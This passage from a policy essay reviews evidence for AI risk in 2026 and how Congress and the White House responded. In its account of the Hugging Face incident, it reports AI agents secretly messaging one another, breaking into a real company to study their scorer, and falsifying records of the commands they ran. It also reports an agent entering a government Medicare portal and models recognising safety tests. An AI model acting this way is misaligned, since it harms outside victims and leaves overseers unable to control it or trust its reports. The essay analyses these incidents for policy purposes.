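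Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could test Claude Mythos Preview directly. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

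The institute gave a partial answer eight months later in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the developers' safeguards were off, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A real company's security staff might notice an intruder and cut it off.

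These results undermine the claim that AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure are far-fetched, but they don't show that such an attack would cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Whether it would also depends on what the network controls, how quickly its operators respond, and whether anyone capable of running the model wants to carry one out.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet.

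METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would detect it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

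OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the incident on 21 July and said the attack implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The attack showed that AI agents could carry out a real intrusion, but not that they could cause harm on the scale SB 1047 addressed, which some groups had called "entirely theoretical". The agents obtained limited private data and some passwords and keys, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes the incident as a "warning shot".

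The attack was a limited loss of control. The agents had set up their main message board on 8 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping them until 19 July, when an alarm flagged unusual activity. Once it knew what was happening, it could shut them down. These agents were only trying to pass a test, but agents trying to do damage could have done a great deal in eleven days.

OpenAI had told the models to hack, weakened their refusals and set them impossible problems, which is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. That reason is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their refusals and OpenAI expects some of them to reach similar capabilities soon.

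The objection also doesn't fit an incident in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The harm was therefore small, but a health research task is closer to ordinary use of agents than a hacking test is.

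On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

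Nobody reported an attack that used the weaknesses. But the potential damage is large, because banks, governments and ordinary websites rely on cryptography, and replacing it takes years. The discovery also shows a benefit of testing models before release, since the companies could warn the US government before anyone else found the same flaws. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets.

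### What legislators did with the findings

Test results first influenced state bills through the developers' own documents. Anthropic announced its safeguards for Opus 4 a month before Bommasani and colleagues published their final report, which Wiener's office quoted to promote SB 53. The staff of California's privacy committee were more cautious and treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason to require disclosure.

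By 2026 supporters of regulation could point to events as well as forecasts, as Representative Erin Houchin did when she backed the FRONTIER Act. Fox observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 but described real incidents a year later, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS urges policymakers to treat the trend as a national security risk needing urgent action.

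Both sides cited the incidents at a Senate hearing that Josh Hawley chaired on 30 September. LaCasse reported that Hawley was unsure whether AI would ever cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about AI agents' attacks on government agencies and companies. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, called the Hugging Face attack "a concrete example" of how agents expose gaps in the law. Blumenthal urged support for the Risk Evaluation Act, his and Hawley's bill on testing advanced models. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

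Republicans who opposed new rules mostly cited competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said America had to remain competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind, according to Roll Call. Neither argument depends on the danger being speculative. Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, a fairly modest step that someone who doubts the larger danger could support.

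The evidence gives a legislator like Hawley strong grounds to act on hacking by AI agents, but little basis for judging the risk of extinction. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Amodei went further that September, worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The July attack makes his worry easier to understand, but it does not show that a takeover could happen that soon.

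### Why developers' own reports are weak evidence

Much of this evidence came from companies that sell the models and so have a conflict of interest. They choose which tests to run, which version of a model to test, and which results to publish. They may exaggerate a capability to impress customers or play down an incident to avoid embarrassment.

| | Who disclosed it | What outsiders could check |
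|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skills | Anthropic, at the model's launch | The AI Security Institute tested it; selected companies used it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | METR read messages and over a thousand transcripts |
| Medicare breach | The Australian government, three months afterwards | The government could examine its own portal |
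| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI, after telling the US government | Government agencies had details; the public did not |

As with Amodei's biology testimony of 2023, publishing the details behind the cryptography announcement could help attackers. Legislators still cannot examine the mathematics, but this time they do not have to rely only on the companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

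OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face attack was thin. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained that OpenAI offered seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. OpenAI was still investigating, and it published a full technical report on 26 August. Its explanation also changed. In July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to steal test solutions. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and OpenAI agreed in August that most of them already had the answers they needed.

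The Medicare breach took longer to emerge. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have caused some of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

A company may also fail to report an incident because it has not understood what happened. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. Anthropic did not find out that its models had broken into real systems during tests until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A law that requires developers to report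 known incidents would miss cases like these until someone looked for them.

Companies' admissions are usually more credible than their reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that its agents had hacked another company. It also paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because restricting the model cost it sales but also made the model sound impressive.

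### Models that notice they are being tested

Some models can now recognise a safety test, so good behaviour in one may not predict good behaviour elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, told Hawley's hearing that models would get better at recognising tests, and that misaligned ones might conceal their goals to avoid being caught or shut down.

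Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. But if half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 5.8 percent. The figures are invented, but the effect is general. Passing is still evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence is much weaker if dangerous models can recognise the test, and a report that gives only the result "passed" would look the same in both cases.

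The fact that a model notices it is being tested doesn't prove that it would behave differently outside the test. A model may also behave worse in a test if it treats the situation as an exercise in which nobody can get hurt. Researchers can partly check this by comparing tests with records of ordinary use, but those records may be unreliable too. In the Hugging Face case, agents worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

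### What outside evaluators can add

METR's investigation for OpenAI shows the value and the limits of giving outsiders access. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read agents' private reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see, and corrected part of the public account. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

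But OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigators would cover. They could not examine its earlier training incidents, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases it had noted. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

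METR acknowledged that while drafting and editing, its staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry, because the company could not refuse the next visit.

Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers work inside a company with the access of an employee throughout a model's development. This would help when models recognise that they are being tested, because the researchers could also watch how a model behaves during training and everyday internal use. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, wanted developers to give outsiders their incident logs and disclose how much computing power they use for safety research. Outsiders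 could then compare that amount with the company's promises, though using more computing power doesn't guarantee good research.

Developers voluntarily adopted versions of Hobbhahn's idea that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

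Government testers do not depend on developers for their income, but the AI Security Institute still needs access to unreleased models and can make mistakes, such as the setup error in its December test. Legislators can reduce their reliance on any one source by requiring developers to keep detailed records, giving outsiders a right to inspect those records, and asking a second group to repeat the most important tests.

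## Congress in autumn 2026: from "speculative" to "hoax"

Until 2026, opponents of frontier AI laws mostly argued that there was no evidence for catastrophic risk. In September 2026, President Trump and some of his allies instead accused the people warning of a catastrophe of acting in bad faith. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it was harder to dismiss loss of control as something that had never happened.

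### Ten days in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned early in the month and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, backed Coxon publicly and put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) complained in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the two had set off a mass panic, and that nobody makes good policy in a panic.

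On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Sam Altman agreed, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

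Trump answered on Monday in a series of posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview Huang was giving in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not take over.

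Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that AI companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The House left for recess that week anyway, after passing a bill on data centres' effect on electricity costs.

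Many Republicans in Congress would not repeat the word "hoax", and more than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote for keeping the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, said the danger was real. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy, who had asked witnesses in 2023 about a "berserk wing" of the AI community, now worried about systems that might become something like an independent species. They are a small share of the Republicans in Congress, and those who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample. But members of the party rarely contradict Trump on the record, especially seven weeks before an election.

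### From doubt to accusation

People who call a danger a hoax are accusing someone of deceiving the public. That accusation is harder to refute than the older objection that the danger is speculative, which better evidence can answer. If Anthropic publishes an alarming test result, someone who believes the danger is a hoax can treat the result as more of the deception. The accusation also needs more support, because the accuser has to show that the people giving the warnings know them to be false.

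David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had already described the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and the growing threat from open-source AI. Johnson also said that a catastrophe always appears shortly before an election. Companies and campaigners do choose when to speak, so some suspicion is fair. But election timing doesn't explain the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed in July, or why so many Republicans would help a campaign against their own party.

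Trump's posts were also inconsistent. According to ABC News, he wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, but if the danger were a hoax, there would have been little to stop. He also wrote that the government had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This is the more familiar argument that existing law is enough, which someone who believes in the danger can also make.

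Johnson defended the president by narrowing his claim, saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Hardly anyone disagrees with that. Even Hubinger, whose estimate was just above 10 percent, would have expected humanity to survive the decade. He and Johnson disagree about whether a chance of that size, if it exists, is tolerable, which Johnson did not discuss.

The attention to extinction made the warnings easier to dismiss. Probability estimates are least reliable for extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, and a senator could vote for any of the main bills without believing in that risk. The best evidence available that month was about hacking, and Hawley and Blumenthal kept to it in a letter asking for a vote on their Risk Evaluation Act. They wrote that recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of AI agents to damage the country's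 computer infrastructure (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their claim is a fair reading of the incidents and implies nothing about extinction.

### Cruz, Scott and Budd on motive

In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), three Republican senators explained why they distrusted the companies' warnings. Ted Cruz of Texas saw "rent-seeking", an economist's term for using the government to gain income at other people's expense. He thought giant companies wanted rules that would lock in their dominance and stop new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that businesses often asked him to regulate them when he was governor, and that the request always meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

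Writers who favour regulation had similar suspicions. Wimbish and Dayen argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that a slowdown might relieve them financially, whatever it did for safety. They also objected to Amodei's suggestion to let the largest companies openly coordinate their pace, which they regarded as a cartel. They wanted the government to use existing laws. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

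Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules would ruin the companies, self-interest can't explain why their leaders asked for them, and the request is some evidence that they were sincere. Cruz believed the same companies would profit, so he and Trump could both be right only if they had different rules in mind.

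Scott also said that people with families shouldn't build something that was going to kill their families. The argument has some force, because what people do is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. But an executive might believe that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful company makes the outcome less bad. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei has given roughly that reason for founding Anthropic. The belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but it could still be true. Coxon, by contrast, left, which is consistent with Scott's argument.

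The companies' own statements give some support to Budd's suspicion. Amodei wrote in November that AI could be among the "best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly or used maliciously", and Anthropic sells such tools. Customers can check separately whether they need them by looking at how often they are attacked.

### What a motive can prove

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. She believes executives would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. A warning then raises her estimate to 25 percent. Suppose she next learns that the executives profit from warnings and would have given one 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no longer evidence of danger, and her estimate goes back to 10 percent.

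A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot normally push her estimate below where it started. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real and *q* is the chance of hearing it if not. The motive raises *q* towards *p*, which lowers the ratio towards 1. She would need evidence about the AI systems themselves to get from 10 percent to "hoax".

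The exception would be if companies with dangerous products usually kept quiet about them, as tobacco companies did. Then *p* could be lower than *q*, and a public warning would be mild evidence of safety. Someone could reasonably believe this of AI companies, but it would not undermine evidence from people who don't sell the models, such as the British government's testers or the Australian government, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent had entered.

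### Companies that asked for rules and gained from them

The motive argument is much stronger when it concerns a law's content. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Many examples from American history support him. From 1938 until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new carriers to the main interstate routes. After Mattel recalled toys coated with lead paint in 2007, Congress required independent safety tests for toys, but Mattel won permission to use its own laboratories, an option that small toymakers could not afford. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the leading brand stay ahead.

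Lead paint poisons children and cigarettes kill people, and in both cases a large company gained from a rule against the danger. A legislator who suspects capture should read the bill to see who has to pay, who can get an exemption and who writes the technical standards. If a clause favours the largest companies, the remedy is usually to change that clause.

By that test, Amodei's suggestion about coordination deserved the suspicion it received. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, because such agreements hurt customers. An agreement to slow down might still be worthwhile if the danger is large enough, but someone other than the companies would have to set its terms and check that it covered only safety.

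The same test applies to bills that Cruz liked. He was helping to negotiate a Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. A senator who thinks companies ask for rules to profit from them should find OpenAI's support as suspicious as Amodei's essay, though that support doesn't prove that the bill would favor OpenAI.

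### China and a delay of 45 days

Johnson, Budd and Trump all argued that a slowdown would help China. Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Johnson warned that a moratorium on AI development would cause America to lose its lead. Altman answered that the government should help by arranging international coordination, which would remove the conflict if China agreed and kept its word.

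This argument works just as well if the danger is real, so nobody who made it needed to call the danger a hoax. Its strength depends on how long a particular law would delay developers. Johnson's argument was good against the pause Bernie Sanders wanted, but weak against a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, which would only have made developers give the government access to a new model at least 45 days before release. If the American lead over China is six months, 45 days is a quarter of it. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because a developer could train its next model while officials examined the last one. Many developers already test for weeks before a release, so the added delay would often be shorter than 45 days.

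### The accord and the Warner bill

Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House on 29 September with the heads of several AI and technology companies, including Amodei, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg. The president and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists layers of internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call, and when reporters asked why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said they were "outstanding people".

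Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document setting out precautions against it. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. It resembles the voluntary promises companies made at the White House and in Seoul under the previous administration. France, Germany and Italy went slightly further in 2023 with a plan for self-regulation under which repeated breaches could lead to sanctions.

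The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committees and debate but fails if a single senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill, which did not yet have a number, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board early access to their models, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really put safety ahead of their share price. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's share sale, which counted slightly in the company's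 favour but did not remove the incentive.

Cruz objected, so the bill failed without a vote. He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own catastrophic risk bill. He complained that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said a federal law had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate on AI hastily.

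These are objections to clauses and procedure, and some are good. A board that writes and enforces the standards with no outside check could act arbitrarily, and no committee had examined the text. His concern about safety doesn't contradict his remark about rent-seeking, since a company can exploit a real danger.

| | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | A "hoax" | Rely on existing powers, voluntary promises and a strong president |
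| Johnson | Overstated | Let companies regulate themselves |
| Cruz | Shares the safety concerns | Pass a federal law that has independent judges and overrides state laws |
| Tillis | Real | Start with industry rules, then write some of them into law |
| Hawley | Deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents; unsure about extinction | Require testing before release |
| Warner | Urgent | Create a safety board with enforceable standards |

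Anyone who counted opponents of Warner's bill as sceptics would put Cruz with Trump. On the danger itself, Cruz was closer to Warner.

### Talks and a hearing

Cruz's call for patience would be more convincing if his own bill were making progress. A draft from the Senate negotiators would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models goes beyond SB 53, so on that point the draft was closer to SB 1047, which opponents had called a response to theoretical harms. But the senators disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On the morning of Warner's attempt, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,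 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, had already said he did not see a proposal ready for a vote.

Hawley held his hearing on 30 September in a Homeland Security subcommittee. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The witnesses included Chris Painter of METR, who had told California's legislators in 2024 what safety tests cost, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. Most of the Republicans present talked about competition with China.

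Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the Risk Evaluation Act, whose programme would test for "adverse AI incidents". The bill defines these to include loss of control, foreign adversaries' use of AI systems as weapons, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Lawmakers who put present harms first could therefore get something from the bill too, although testing a model before release will not reveal much about its effect on wages. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it", though the bill includes fines of at least $1 million a day.

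### After the election

By October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the AI companies' leaders, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. That month Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

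A majority will not be enough to pass a strict law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light rules that address the main concerns. Londono had accepted in May that more powerful models would carry more risk, but argued that a government that meets every advance with panic and heavier regulation has no real policy.

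The Cato Institute argues that AI's future is as hard to predict in 2026 as the internet's was in 1996. It says Congress should do as it did then, leaving a general-purpose technology free and responding narrowly to problems with particular applications. This repeats the argument for regulating uses rather than models, with the internet as an example of American success. Scott Wiener had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history when he told California's legislators that they had waited too long to regulate social media. Both are right about part of the internet, so the comparison cannot settle much.

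Cato makes an exception for specific problems such as cybersecurity. That seems to leave room for a law on AI agents that break into computers, although the Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's test, before there was an application to regulate. Congress could also answer the complaint about panic by deciding in advance which test results would trigger which duties. Developers would then know what to expect from the next model, and legislators would not have to improvise after every announcement.

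### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had complained that politics was slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. On 30 November he set out what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

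*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. If so, a figure such as Hubinger's 10 percent is partly a prediction about legislation, and a good law would make it wrong. This view is reasonable, but it makes such forecasts even harder to test. Amodei's assurance that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is also a forecast, with no better support than the others.

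Terry reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September Cruz had accused the large AI companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. The charge fits the outside tests and resident evaluators in Amodei's plan, which cost a large developer about as much as a smaller one and so burden the smaller one more. It fits the waiting period badly, because the company with the strongest model would lose the most time and its rivals could use the delay to catch up. It fits the power to block training worst of all. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the administration had temporarily banned one of its models, so Anthropic would be taking a considerable gamble if it gave the government more power over its training in the hope of controlling the government.

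Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it required a sacrifice, though a company can easily survive a six-week delay.

China is a more serious difficulty for Amodei's plan than for Warner's bill, because Amodei's waiting period would recur with each much stronger model. Two 90-day waits in a year would use up the whole six-month lead assumed earlier if research stopped completely during each one. Staff could keep working with older models, so the loss would be smaller than that, but it would grow as developers relied more on AI for their research. Supporters of the plan therefore need either an estimate of how much the waits would slow research or an agreement with China.

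### A case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. Kapoor and Narayanan were the critics of extinction forecasts, and Bommasani had helped lead the California report behind SB 53. The three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI doing AI research, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose answers can be checked and on open-ended ones.

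They favour reforming institutions, and they call society's resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected defence. Examples include repairing software before attackers find its flaws and the controls on weapon-making tools that Lofgren and Eshoo proposed in 2024. Such measures work whether the model is Californian, Chinese or downloaded. They also don't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction, and repaired software is useful even if no catastrophe happens.

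Resilience is only a partial answer to people like Coxon. It helps against dangers that defenders understand, but a system its developers cannot control might find a weakness nobody has thought of. Resilience can also be slow. Newer standards already existed to replace the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses, but both companies expected the switch to take months. No federal law had required them to run the tests that revealed the weaknesses, or to tell the government about them.
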